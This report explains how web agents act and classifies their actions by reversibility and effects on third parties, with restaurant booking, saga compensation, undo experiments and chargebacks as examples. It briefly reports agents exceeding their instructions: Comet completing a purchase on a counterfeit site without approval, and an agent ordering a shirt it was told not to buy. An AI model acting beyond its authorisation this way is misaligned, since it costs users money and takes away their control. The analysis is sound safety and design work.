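# Classifying web agent actions by reversibility and effects on third parties

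## How a web agent acts, and where its effects begin

A web agent is an AI system that reads and operates websites for a user by clicking, typing or calling functions that a site offers. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request for a dinner table on Friday, and the agent works through the pages, often in accounts where the user is already signed in. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, while the framework Browser Use controls an ordinary browser from outside. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) also lists Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome. These agents' actions range from reading a page, which changes almost nothing, to posting, buying, sending messages and deleting. It helps to sort the actions by whether the user can undo them and whom they affect besides the user.

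Agents can now complete a purchase, from finding the product to paying for it. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live figures from a fraud-prevention company, reports that agent orders on the company's merchant network around Black Friday 2026 were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. The multiple probably owes a good deal to a tiny starting point, since surveys still find few users. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% used agentic AI and 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. The public relations firm behind the survey sells help with appearing in AI answers. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

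### The observe-and-act loop

The language model in a web agent does not control the browser directly. A surrounding program, the harness, connects the two in a loop that Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, find in most current agents. The harness captures the current page and gives it to the model, along with the task and a record of earlier steps. The model names the next action. The harness performs it, then captures the page again to show the model the result. The loop repeats until the task is complete, which can take tens of rounds for booking a trip or completing a checkout.

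The capture comes in three forms. A screenshot is a picture of the visible page. The page code is the HTML the browser uses to draw the page. The accessibility tree is a simplified outline that browsers produce for screen readers, listing each element's role (button, link, text box) and label. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study that tests web agents, shows one wiki home page in all three forms. A link home appears as a group of tags in the code, a short numbered line in the tree, and a word in the screenshot. Some agents pair the code with a matching screenshot, which *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) calls hybrid.

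How the model refers to page elements depends on whether the page is captured as text or as a screenshot. With text, the harness numbers the elements and the model replies with something like "click [1582]", as in Iqbal's example. With a screenshot, the model has to give a position. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use shows a model returning a left click 405 pixels across and 157 down, then typing the word "penguin". The tool in that guide has nine actions: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press a key, type, wait and take a screenshot.

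The model does not always see the screen between actions. In OpenAI's format, a single reply can hold several actions for the harness to run in order. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI instead recommends that the model write a short script, which may contain loops and conditions. The guide advises taking a new screenshot after each short group of actions, but within a group, the model can open a form with one click and send a payment with the next before it has seen the form.

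Pages also change while the model is thinking. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents base each action on what they observed before or at the start of a reasoning step. An action that suited the observed page can therefore be wrong by the time the agent clicks. If a list re-sorts in those few seconds, a different button may be at the same coordinates.

### One click, many effects

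A web agent uses the same gestures for harmless actions and grave ones. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent agent whose web tools include opening an address, reading the page structure, hovering, clicking, and ticking or unticking a box. The full entry for clicking is "Click the referenced element," which covers both opening a menu and sending a month's salary to a stranger. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a click "low-level and weakly semantic" and adds that it can still be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

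The missing information is in the page around the button. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a click that means "open the date-picker for the departure date", which nobody could guess from the click alone. Labels help, but the same label can have different effects. A "+" button may create a folder on one screen and add a contact on another, and "Save" may behave differently when the user is editing a record than when they are creating one. Both examples come from *HATS* (2026), a paper on training agents to handle such ambiguity.

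Typing into a form can also disclose information before anyone presses a button, because a page's scripts can pass keystrokes to the site. OpenAI's guide tells developers to count typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it.

Jiang and colleagues would replace most clicking with "web verbs", which are named functions with defined inputs and outputs. An overseer could learn far more from a call to a function named "cancel subscription" than from a click at coordinates 405, 157. However, public interfaces of this kind mostly cover searching and looking things up. The steps that complete a task, such as cancelling a subscription after several pages of offers to stay, often exist only as pages in a signed-in browser, so an overseer has to infer their effects from the click and its context.

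### Page, server and world

A web agent's action can change the page, the site's server or the world outside the site. Reloading the page usually clears changes to it, such as an open menu, a scroll position or a half-filled form. The server stores bookings, orders, posts and account settings, and keeps them after the user closes the browser. Effects in the outside world are whatever people and other organisations do because a record changed, such as a cook ordering fish for a booking or a reader remembering a post.

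*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores a site by trying paths and backing out of them. The paper separates temporary state (page elements, scrolling, open tabs) from persistent state (server data, plus the cookies and other storage that a site leaves in the browser). It classes actions that affect only temporary state as safe and actions that affect persistent state as destructive. This distinction is sensible for an agent that needs to know whether it can back out of a path. As a general classification it is coarse, because saving a language preference and deleting an account both count as destructive, and it leaves out real-world consequences.

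The agent sees only the nearest of the three places. Dihan and colleagues stress that it has no direct access to hidden server data, so a banner reading "Your table is booked" is evidence of a change on the server, but it could be wrong or late. The screen never shows what the restaurant does next. Restarting the agent does not cancel a booking, and it may not recover the agent's earlier session either. OpenAI's guide warns developers that the model's conversation and the browser have separate state, and that resuming a conversation does not restore a browser session or a login.

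### Booking a table, step by step

Restaurant booking is a fair test case because people want agents to do it and agents already do. In Rijo's survey report, more respondents would delegate it than any other task, at 12%. Google's AI Mode has taken restaurant bookings in the United States since November 2025 and in the United Kingdom since April 2026. The server's side of the task is also unusually well documented. Wix's *The Reservation Lifecycle*, a guide for developers using the website builder's restaurant software, lists every status a booking can have. The table follows a user who asks for dinner for two on Friday at 19:30, at a restaurant that accepts bookings automatically and takes no deposit.

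| Step | The agent's gesture | On the page | On the server | For other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for times | Sets date and party size, reads the list | The list of times changes | No booking exists | Nothing |
| Choose 19:30 | Clicks a time | A form for contact details opens | A booking appears with the status "held" and expires after 10 minutes | Other diners cannot take those seats for now |
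| Fill in the form | Types a name and phone number | The fields fill up | The hold continues | Nothing new |
| Confirm | Clicks the confirm button | A confirmation appears | "Held" becomes "reserved" | The restaurant keeps the table; other diners lose it for the evening |
| Friday evening | None | Nothing | "Seated" and then "finished", or "no-show" | Staff serve two guests, or wait for them |

Checking availability has no effects, by design. Google's *Reservations End-to-End examples* has one request that returns whether each time is available and a separate one, CreateBooking, that makes the booking. But when the agent chooses a time, the server holds seats that no one else can then book, even though the agent sees only a new form and the click seems like opening a menu. ResDiary, another booking system, also holds the table, shows the customer a timer, and releases the table to others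 if the booking isn't completed in time. An agent that compared four restaurants by clicking a time at each would briefly hold four tables for one couple.

The committing step is the single action, often one click, at which a change takes effect outside the page. Each change has its own committing step. The click on 19:30 places the ten-minute hold, and the click on the confirm button makes the booking that the user asked for. Until the agent confirms, the user can back out by closing the tab, and the hold lapses on its own. After that, somebody has to cancel the booking to undo it, which is a new action with its own rules.

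The same button can also commit the user to different things, depending on settings the agent may never see. If the restaurant approves bookings by hand, confirming gives the booking a status of "requested" until staff accept or decline it. If the restaurant requires payment, confirming starts another ten-minute wait for payment details, and the table becomes "reserved" only once the payment goes through, so the step that commits the user comes one screen later.

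*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 4,939 website actions with human risk labels, treats typing a review as safe and posting it as high-risk, which puts the boundary at the step that commits the action. Models have trouble identifying this step. Scale AI, a partner in the project, reports that even models trained on the collection flagged checkout buttons that did not finalise any purchase.

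Once the booking is made, it restricts the user and can lead to penalties. According to OpenTable's *Helping restaurants manage no-shows*, OpenTable users cannot make another reservation within two hours of the first, and they lose their account after four no-shows in twelve months. Wix's *Sample Flows* explains that a restaurant may also require a card guarantee or prepayment and charge for a late cancellation.

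A reservation also binds the restaurant and affects people the agent never encounters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenTable begins adding a 2% service fee to some transactions* (2026) describes a pizzeria with 48 dining-room seats whose co-owner said staff were turning away walk-in guests to hold tables for parties that never showed up. The pizzeria now takes a card number and charges $15 a person for a no-show, after a 20-minute grace period, three reminder texts and a phone call. A guest who answers and cancels pays nothing. If an agent entered the wrong phone number, the user would miss the texts and the call. The restaurant's records show "canceled" whether the user cancels on Wednesday or at 19:25 on Friday, but only the Wednesday cancellation leaves much time to fill the table.

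### Reversibility, severity and authorisation

Whether the user can undo an action and whom it affects are separate questions, and the answer to one is a poor guide to the other. Holding a restaurant table affects strangers even though the hold expires within ten minutes. Deleting the only copy of one's own notes can't be undone, but it affects nobody else. Whether an action can be undone depends on conditions such as who can restore the earlier state and whether anyone has acted on the change in the meantime. Third parties are anyone affected other than the user and the agent's developer, such as the restaurant, the recipient of a message, or a couple who wanted the table.

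Severity, the amount of harm an action does, is separate from reversibility. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort AI agents' tools into five reversibility classes. They deliberately leave severity out of these classes because an action can do serious harm before someone makes up for it. For example, if an agent pays the rent twice, the landlord might return the money after a week, but by then the user's electricity payment might have bounced. In contrast, a text reading "on my way" can't be taken back once the recipient has read it, but it does almost no harm.

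Zheng and colleagues combine reversibility and effects on others in one scale. The lowest level covers trivial effects that the user can undo at once, the middle level covers minor, reversible effects on the user alone, and the highest covers "significant or irreversible consequences that may affect others" or that carry legal, financial or ethical risk. Posting a public review and deleting an account both get the highest level, even though the reviewer can often take the review down after people have read it, while the account may be lost for good and matter only to its owner. A single label may be enough for deciding when to stop an agent, but it is much less useful for working out what to do after a mistake.

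Authorisation concerns what the user allowed, and it has two layers, the instruction the user gave and the access that comes with a signed-in browser. A website can normally check only the access. Waghmare and Sufi point out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. Iqbal recounts a test on a counterfeit Walmart site, where researchers told Comet to order an Apple Watch. On some attempts the agent entered the user's stored address and card without pausing for approval, and the order went through in seconds. The request was genuine and the card was the user's own, but neither fact would help a real customer get the money back. Conversely, an agent that puts an unwanted item in a shopping cart has gone beyond its instructions, but the item can be removed with another click. Many products ask for the user's approval before certain actions.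 This approval gives the agent permission to send an email, for example, but if the email is addressed to the wrong client, that client still receives it.

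## What makes an action reversible

Waghmare and Sufi reserve the term "exact restoration" for actions that meet three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must be able to restore that state with its existing access and without anyone's help. Finally, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An undo button doesn't guarantee exact restoration. It may put an archived email back exactly where it was, but it may also cancel an order for a fee or hide a post that two hundred people have already read.

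### Three ways to fail

An action can fail any one of the three conditions while meeting the other two. Suppose an agent clicks "Reset to defaults" on a page with forty notification settings. The user could tick the boxes again, and no outsider has noticed anything, but neither the site nor the user kept a list of the old choices. A screenshot taken before the click would make the reset reversible if it showed all forty settings and the harness kept it.

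Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder changes the user's own role from owner to editor. The activity log shows the old role, and nobody else has opened the folder since. But an editor can't appoint an owner, so the user has to ask a colleague to restore the role. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, an audit log can record the earlier state without giving the user the power to restore it.

The user knows what the timeline looked like before a public post, and deleting the post takes effect at once, but people who read it still know what was in it and may have taken screenshots.

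Under this definition, the same change can be reversible for one person and not for another. An administrator who can change ownership could repair the shared folder in seconds. Reversibility also changes with time. Publishing a post meets all three conditions until the first stranger reads it. The agent has to decide before it clicks, when it can only guess how soon someone will read the post.

Waghmare and Sufi count intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. They are more lenient about incidental notifications. Moving a calendar event would count as restorable if the user can move it back, even though the guests may have received an email about the change. They admit that the distinction between intended delivery and incidental notifications needs clearer guidance.

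### Compensation and the saga pattern

Cancelling a hotel booking for a fee is compensation, a later action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. The room is available again, but the user has lost the $40 fee. Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable only if a known further step leads to a state the user accepts as equivalent, at a limited cost that the user can find out in advance. A refund button alone doesn't show that a purchase is compensable, because the shop may keep the delivery charge or pay in store credit.

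The idea comes from databases. A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, which either happens completely or not at all, and it often locks the records involved until the group is finished. This works well for changes that take milliseconds. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, considered jobs that take hours or days and would keep everyone else waiting. They split such a job into short transactions T1, T2, ..., Tn, each of which takes effect at once, and pair these with compensating transactions C1, C2 and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps succeed, or the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

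T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of an airline booking. Suppose 40 seats are booked, a saga books one more, and another customer then books another, making 42. If the compensating transaction reset the count to 40, the count would omit the other customer. It has to subtract one instead, leaving 41. Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore require compensation to undo a step semantically, but not necessarily to restore the database's earlier state.

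Compensating for an action can't undo what other people have already done in response to it. If a saga reserves a plane seat and later cancels it, other customers see one fewer seat in the meantime, and the cancellation doesn't bring back someone who found the flight full and booked elsewhere. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept this so that other transactions don't have to wait for the whole saga to finish.

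Sagas require the program to name the compensating transaction, with any details it will need, as each step ends. Web agents would benefit from doing the same. An agent that books a room should save the confirmation number and the cancellation deadline while they are on the screen.

### Two agent systems with an undo

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga pattern to teams of language-model agents. Its worked example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with five bookings made in order: the flight out, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the basic rule is to cancel the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight. To avoid cancelling more than it needs to, the system also keeps a map of which bookings depend on which. It stores confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the models'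 conversation.

Each cancellation follows the seller's terms, including any fees. The paper claims "a coherently compensated return to the original state" after a failure, but the user may not get all their money back even if the itinerary is restored.

The reported tests cover planning, not real cancellations. In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four models problems such as organising a Thanksgiving dinner, then told them that one relative's plane would land three hours late. Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, against explicit instructions. A model that forgets a fire-safety rule could also forget a cancellation deadline, so it makes sense to store such constraints outside the model. But these models are long out of date, and the tests don't show how well compensation works with real sellers.

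An agent also needs to know whether the original action happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 36 workflows and 36 faults for testing how agents recover, gives an example in which a payment service charges the card but its reply gets lost, so the agent sees only a timeout. If the agent tries again, the user may pay twice, and if it gives up, the user may have paid for an abandoned order.

Exact restoration is more practical when the agent controls the whole system. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. The system records the current state before running each repair plan, which can have at most 20 commands. It also compares the severity of the fault before and after the plan, using a score that adds up alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score has risen, an undo agent reverses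 the recorded changes, starting with the most recent. In one example, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

STRATUS rejects destructive commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two benchmarks, its success rate at fixing faults was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to its ability to try a repair, undo it and try another.

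This is restoration rather than the saga's compensation, and it depends on conditions the web doesn't meet. Only one agent at a time may change the system, but a web agent can't lock a shop while it decides what to do. Chen and colleagues concede that some operations, including those that involve outside parties, would need compensation instead. Even inside the cloud, the guarantee applies only between repair plans. During one routine upgrade, for example, the score rises from 15 to 22 as the service scales down to zero running copies, then falls to 11. Other agents never observe the score of 22, but a customer who opened the service at that moment would probably get an error.

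### A ratio for whole tasks

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes of action to assess what is lost when users change their minds while an agent is working.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | The action doesn't change the world | Reading a file |
| Reversible (R) | An inverse exists, and doing the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was | Creating a file, then deleting it |
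| Compensable (K) | No exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to a state that fits the new instructions | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible (X) | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

The name "idempotent" is confusing. In mathematics, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the paper gives that formula too. Deleting a file meets this definition, but the file is still gone. The argument works only if "idempotent" means that the action changes nothing.

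The reversibility ratio of a task T is the share of its available tools in the I and R classes:

ρ(T) = (number of I tools + number of R tools) / (number of all tools)

One of the paper's test tasks is planning an event in 15 steps. Eight steps are searches and private drafts (I and R), five send messages or make bookings (K), and two are payments (X). If each step has its own tool, the ratio of I and R tools to all tools is 8/15, or about 0.53.

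Zhai and colleagues derive an "irreversibility cost principle" from the four classes. If a new instruction conflicts with an earlier action, undoing that action carries no penalty for I, usually a small one for R, and one that no algorithm can avoid for K. For X, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. The principle follows directly from the definitions, so it is more a clear restatement than a discovery. It still gives good practical advice, because a better model can't unsend an email, but a better tool or a different order of steps can reduce the damage.

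The ratio is a weaker guide. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions should contain at least (1 − ρ) × n costly ones on average, but this requires an assumption about how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with one tool that reads pages and one that pays has a ratio of 0.5, but if it reads 99 pages and pays once, only one action in a hundred is costly. The ratio also ignores order. An agent that pays last has the same ratio as one that pays first, though its user has far more time to change course.

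Zhai and colleagues tested how an agent should respond when a new instruction contradicts something it has already done. They ran DeepSeek-V3 1,008 times on three simulated tasks, interrupting it just after its first K or X action with an instruction that contradicted that action. Their method finds the earliest conflicting action, compensates for it and anything later that needs undoing, and replans from there. A second model scored the results from 1 to 5. The method averaged 3.07 and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Restarting the whole task scored about the same, 3.17, but discarded 11.41 steps.

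Adding the new instruction and carrying on without undoing anything scored 2.78. The difference disappeared on the tasks that were hardest to reverse. At a ratio of 0.25 both approaches scored 2.92, and at 0.5 carrying on scored slightly higher, 2.96 against 2.84. Since the tools were simulated, no hotel could refuse a cancellation and no recipient could act on the wrong email before the correction arrived.

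### Undo windows, stages and residue

An undo window is the period during which a user can still take back an action. Gmail's "Undo Send" delays a message for up to 30 seconds, and undoing it in that time is exact restoration because the recipient never gets anything. Many chat apps instead deliver a message at once and let the sender delete it afterwards, often leaving a notice in its place. The recipient may read the message within a second of delivery, even if the sender can delete it for another day.

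An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. An agent that checks the address right after sending an email can catch an error within Gmail's 30-second undo window, but a user who reads the agent's summary after lunch will be too late.

Purchases usually become harder to reverse in stages. Removing an item from a shopping cart takes one click. After the order, many shops still allow free cancellation until they pack the parcel. After it ships, the user often has to wait for it, send it back and perhaps pay the postage. If the user has opened the box, the shop may refuse the return. A label such as "compensable" for the agent's click on "Place order" should therefore come with a deadline.

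A successful undo can still leave traces. A cancelled meeting leaves two emails in each guest's inbox, and a refunded purchase leaves two lines on the bank statement. These traces are usually tolerable. The problem is more serious when an undo also removes something another person did in the meantime, as would happen in the airline example if the database restored the old seat count.

### Testing undo on files, databases and drafts

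Waghmare and Sufi tested several kinds of undo in controlled conditions. In the file experiment, an agent's edit changed a text file, and in some runs a later edit stood in for a colleague's work. They compared three ways to recover:

- writing the whole saved copy back
- writing it back only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit
- a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's changes

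The test compared three methods of undoing an agent's edit to a file, using four text variants in four situations, for a total of 48 runs. When nobody had edited the file later, all three methods restored it perfectly. When a colleague had later edited a different paragraph, writing the whole saved copy back always erased the colleague's edit. The cautious method stopped without changing the file, while the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge also stopped. In the remaining runs, no saved copy was available, and the test system withheld the agent's edit.

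The next experiment covered Git, which tracks versions of a project, and SQLite, a small database. Waghmare and Sufi tried six tools in 16 situations, with two text variants each. Undoing an ordinary Git commit, a saved snapshot, worked. If the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the same undo restored the files but lost the markers for the pending merge. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file remained on disk.

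In SQLite, deleting a newly created table usually restored the earlier state. Tables that number their rows automatically left behind an empty internal table, a harmless residue. The undo did more harm when someone had already added a row to the new table. Deleting the table destroyed that row, but the database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the states before and after would have missed the loss.

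Changing a value in an existing row was also recoverable, by saving the old value first and writing it back only if nobody had changed the row since. If someone had, the write-back did nothing and the newer value stayed in place. The database's own ROLLBACK command could not undo the change, because it was already final when the tool returned.

The browser experiment is the closest to a web agent's usual tasks. In Chromium 158, Firefox 160 and Safari 18.5, Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a test page, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. They used two drafts for each condition and repeated every case.

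| How the page kept the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Lost | Full text | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved for the session | Lost | Full text | Lost |
| Plain text box, saved in the browser at every edit | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Full text | First edit only |
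| Rich text editor, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Unsaved text in a rich text editor, which allows formatting such as bold type, was lost in every browser tested, whichever way the researchers tried to recover it. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same profile also erased unsaved text in plain text boxes.

Closing a tab can destroy an hour of the user's writing, although Dihan and colleagues count open tabs as temporary state that an agent can safely change. Many real sites save drafts on their own servers, a case this experiment didn't cover, so an agent should look for a sign that the site has saved the text before closing a tab.

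Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to test particular claims, and the later edits always came one at a time. The experiments therefore show that ordinary undo commands can fail, but they don't estimate how often this happens on real websites.

### Refunds, chargebacks and withdrawal rights

A buyer can rarely reverse a payment without someone else's cooperation. The usual order is to ask the seller first and then the card company, according to *How can I get a refund on a product or service*, a guide from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. A reversal by the card company is called a chargeback.

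Reversing a purchase through a chargeback takes much longer than making it. In the United States, the card company has 30 days to acknowledge a written dispute and 90 days or two billing cycles to investigate it, according to the LA County Department of Consumer and Business Affairs. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The time to start a dispute is also limited, often to around 60 days from the statement date, according to U.S. Bank. A small wrong purchase by an agent could easily go unnoticed for that long.

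An agent's mistake also doesn't fit the usual grounds for a refund well. The CFPB's examples are a defective product and one that "wasn't what you ordered". If the agent orders the wrong size and the shop sends that size, the shop has done nothing wrong, so the user depends on the shop's return policy or a legal right to withdraw from the purchase.

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers such a right for most online purchases. They have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason, counted from delivery for goods and from the contract for services. They usually pay to send goods back, and the seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge. This is compensation, and an agent could look up its terms before buying.

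The exceptions include custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, and sealed software or recordings that the buyer has opened. Hotel rooms, car rentals, catering and leisure events booked for a fixed date are also exempt. The right therefore does not cover many tasks that people might give an agent, such as booking a hotel or buying concert tickets. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so shoppers there rely mainly on the seller's policy.

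### Who pays for an agent's mistake

For now, the user often bears the loss when an agent makes an unwanted purchase. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) compares an agent to a person whom the user has given a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised. The article relies on the head of Nametag, an identity-verification company, and cites no law or court ruling, so it is better evidence of how banks behave than of what a judge would decide.

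An action can be hard to reverse partly because it is hard to prove what the user authorized. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have received a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier and that didn't include that day's restriction.

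The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address some of this. It would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, and direct the US standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify what a user had delegated. But Fortune notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the agent, the shop and the payment service.

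Whether a purchase can be reversed also depends on the payment method. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A New York enforcement attorney said there that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This proposal would put the cost on the party best able to fix the software, but it is not yet the general rule.

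In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and has sent the company the customer's authenticated intent to buy. American Express describes this as a future service, while Kiplinger lists it as the only such card protection currently available. For everyone else, Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss even if every refund request fails.

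## Effects on people other than the user

A third-party effect is a change that an agent's action causes for someone other than the user and the agent's developer. For example, a client might open an email containing another client's prices, or a diner might have to go elsewhere because an agent booked the last table. A separate account with a small balance limits what the user can lose to an agent's mistake, but it doesn't protect the client or the diner.

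A classification of actions can easily leave out people other than the user. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2025) classifies the consequences of actions in phone apps. The first draft of its classification had five categories: what the user intends, changes to the interface, effects on the user, reversibility, and how often people perform the action. None covered effects on other people. The researchers added a category, "Impact on Other Users", after four one-hour workshops with 12 specialists in language models, AI safety and interfaces. It covers changes to other people's data, their privacy and their view of the sender, which matter most in messaging and social media.

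The category "other users" is narrower than "third parties" because it covers only people on the same system or a related one. For example, a post might accuse a plumber of theft when the plumber has no account on that site or any other.

### Four kinds of effect

**Disclosure** means that someone learns something, as when an agent replies to a whole mailing list instead of one person or pastes a customer's address into a public form. A backup can't undo this, because someone already knows the information. Waghmare and Sufi's rules therefore let whoever deploys an agent move an action into a milder reversibility class for a documented reason, such as a saved copy of the old state, but not if the action discloses something.

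**Burden** means that someone has to respond or spend resources. If an agent invites 40 people to a meeting and each takes 30 seconds to check a calendar and answer, the invitation uses 20 minutes of their time in total. Drawing on the workshops, Zhang and colleagues count changes in labour as well as money for much the same reason.

**A changed entitlement** means that someone gains or loses access, money or a place, as when an agent removes a colleague from a shared folder or buys the last seat on a train. Gains count because they can harm other people. An agent that gives a stranger editing rights to a folder may expose everyone else whose work is in it.

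**A changed opinion** may be about the user or someone else. A curt email makes its recipient think less of the user, and a one-star review makes its readers think less of a cook. The email mainly harms the user, but the opinion is the recipient's, and the user can't simply reset it. The cook may lose customers without ever seeing the review.

One action can have all four effects. Suppose an agent emails a price quote to the wrong client. The client learns what a competitor pays, has to work out whether to answer, and concludes that the user is careless. If the quote was a binding offer, the client may also have gained the right to buy at that price. The user can try to withdraw the offer, tell the client to ignore the message and apologise, but the client will still know the competitor's price. Listing the effects separately shows which ones a later action can still repair.

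### Independence from reversibility

Reversibility and effects on other people are separate properties, and each combination of the two has ordinary examples on the web.

| | Affects only the user | Affects someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **The user can put the site's records back** | Archiving an email, then returning it to the inbox | Reserving the last table, then cancelling an hour later |
| **The user can't put the records back** | Purging the only copy of a private file | Closing a shared project and permanently deleting everyone's work in it |

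Suppose a web agent books a restaurant's last free table and cancels an hour later. The booking system shows the table as free again, but a couple who searched during that hour found the restaurant full and ate somewhere else. They lost the chance to book the table, and the cancellation did not restore it.

In the table, reversibility concerns only the site's records, because a stricter test would mix it with effects on other people. Under Waghmare and Sufi's standard of exact restoration, the reservation stopped being reversible once the couple saw that the restaurant was full. That standard is sensible for deciding whether an undo really worked, but it makes reversibility depend partly on effects on other people. A classification that uses both properties should make clear which one determines how an action is classified.

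There are examples of all four combinations of reversibility and third-party effects, so neither irreversibility nor an effect on third parties implies the other. The examples don't show how often the two occur together, but on real sites they probably often do, because sending and publishing both expose information to other people, and the user can't undo their having read it.

### Where to draw the boundary

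By the definition above, a shop is a third party to a purchase, since it loses stock, gains money and has to pack the parcel. But the shop set up its website to make such sales, so a practical answer is to count it as affected and note that it invited the effect. That invitation covers orders the buyer means to keep, but hardly covers an agent that places five orders to compare delivery dates and cancels four, leaving the shop with extra work and no money from the cancelled orders. If an order takes the last item in stock, another shopper who wanted it also loses out, whether or not the order is later cancelled.

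**Read receipts.** On services with read receipts, the sender can see that a message has been opened, so an action that looks like reading also discloses information. An agent that opens 30 messages to summarise them may leave 30 people thinking that the user has read their message and chosen not to answer. The user could explain afterwards, but few people would write to all 30 senders. Read receipts should therefore count as a third-party effect, usually a minor one.

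**Server load.** Every page an agent loads uses server capacity that the site's owner pays for. A single visit uses too little for anyone to notice. Ten thousand agents that each check a small theatre's ticket page every minute could slow the site for everyone, even though each visit would look the same as a harmless one.

**Recommendation feeds.** If an agent browses for a fishing rod as a birthday present, the user's feed may show fishing rods for a week. This affects a third party only if someone else shares the account or if the site uses one person's browsing to decide what others see. Zhang and colleagues exclude such passive effects because they consider them subtle and hard to quantify.

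These cases suggest two possible rules. A narrow rule counts an effect only if it follows directly from the action and the affected person could notice it. A wide rule counts any change to another person's situation, however indirect.

The main argument for the narrow rule is that an agent can apply it before it clicks. The agent can often tell from the page that a button will send an email to Maria, but not how a site's ranking system will use the visit. A wide rule would also cover nearly every action, since any page load adds a little to someone's costs, so it would be of little use for sorting them. Labels would vary more under a wide rule, too. Waghmare and Sufi's convention ignores incidental notifications, and they acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every one might choose a higher class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings, with an AI proposing most of the answers,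 he put 67 in a higher class. One reason was different assumptions about what outsiders might observe, though the paper doesn't report how many of the 67 changes they explain.

One argument for the wide rule is that small effects add up, and agents can easily repeat them. Another is that important effects can be indirect. For example, if an agent reports a stranger's post as abusive, the stranger is affected only if a moderator or an automated system acts on the report. A strict reading of "directly" would exclude this effect, even though the agent filed the report to get the post removed.

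The narrow rule can cover this last case if it also counts effects that the action is meant to produce, and if "notice" means notice by the person affected. When the restaurant's server began a ten-minute hold, the agent's screen showed only a contact form, but another diner could see that the time was no longer available. With those two changes, the narrow rule works reasonably well for judging a single click. The wide rule suits decisions about volume, which developers and site owners are better placed to make. For example, it is sensible to limit how often an agent may reload a page, but it would be silly to ask a user to approve one page load because of server load.

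### Can a user consent for other people?

When a product asks the user to approve an email, the recipient has no part in the decision. One can turn this into an argument that the user's approval is not enough:

1. An action that affects a person in a way that matters to them requires that person's consent.
2. Only that person, or someone they have authorised, can give this consent.
3. The people whom a web agent affects have seldom authorised the user to consent for them.
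4. A user who approves an action gives only the user's own consent.
5. Therefore, the user's approval does not supply the consent that the action requires.

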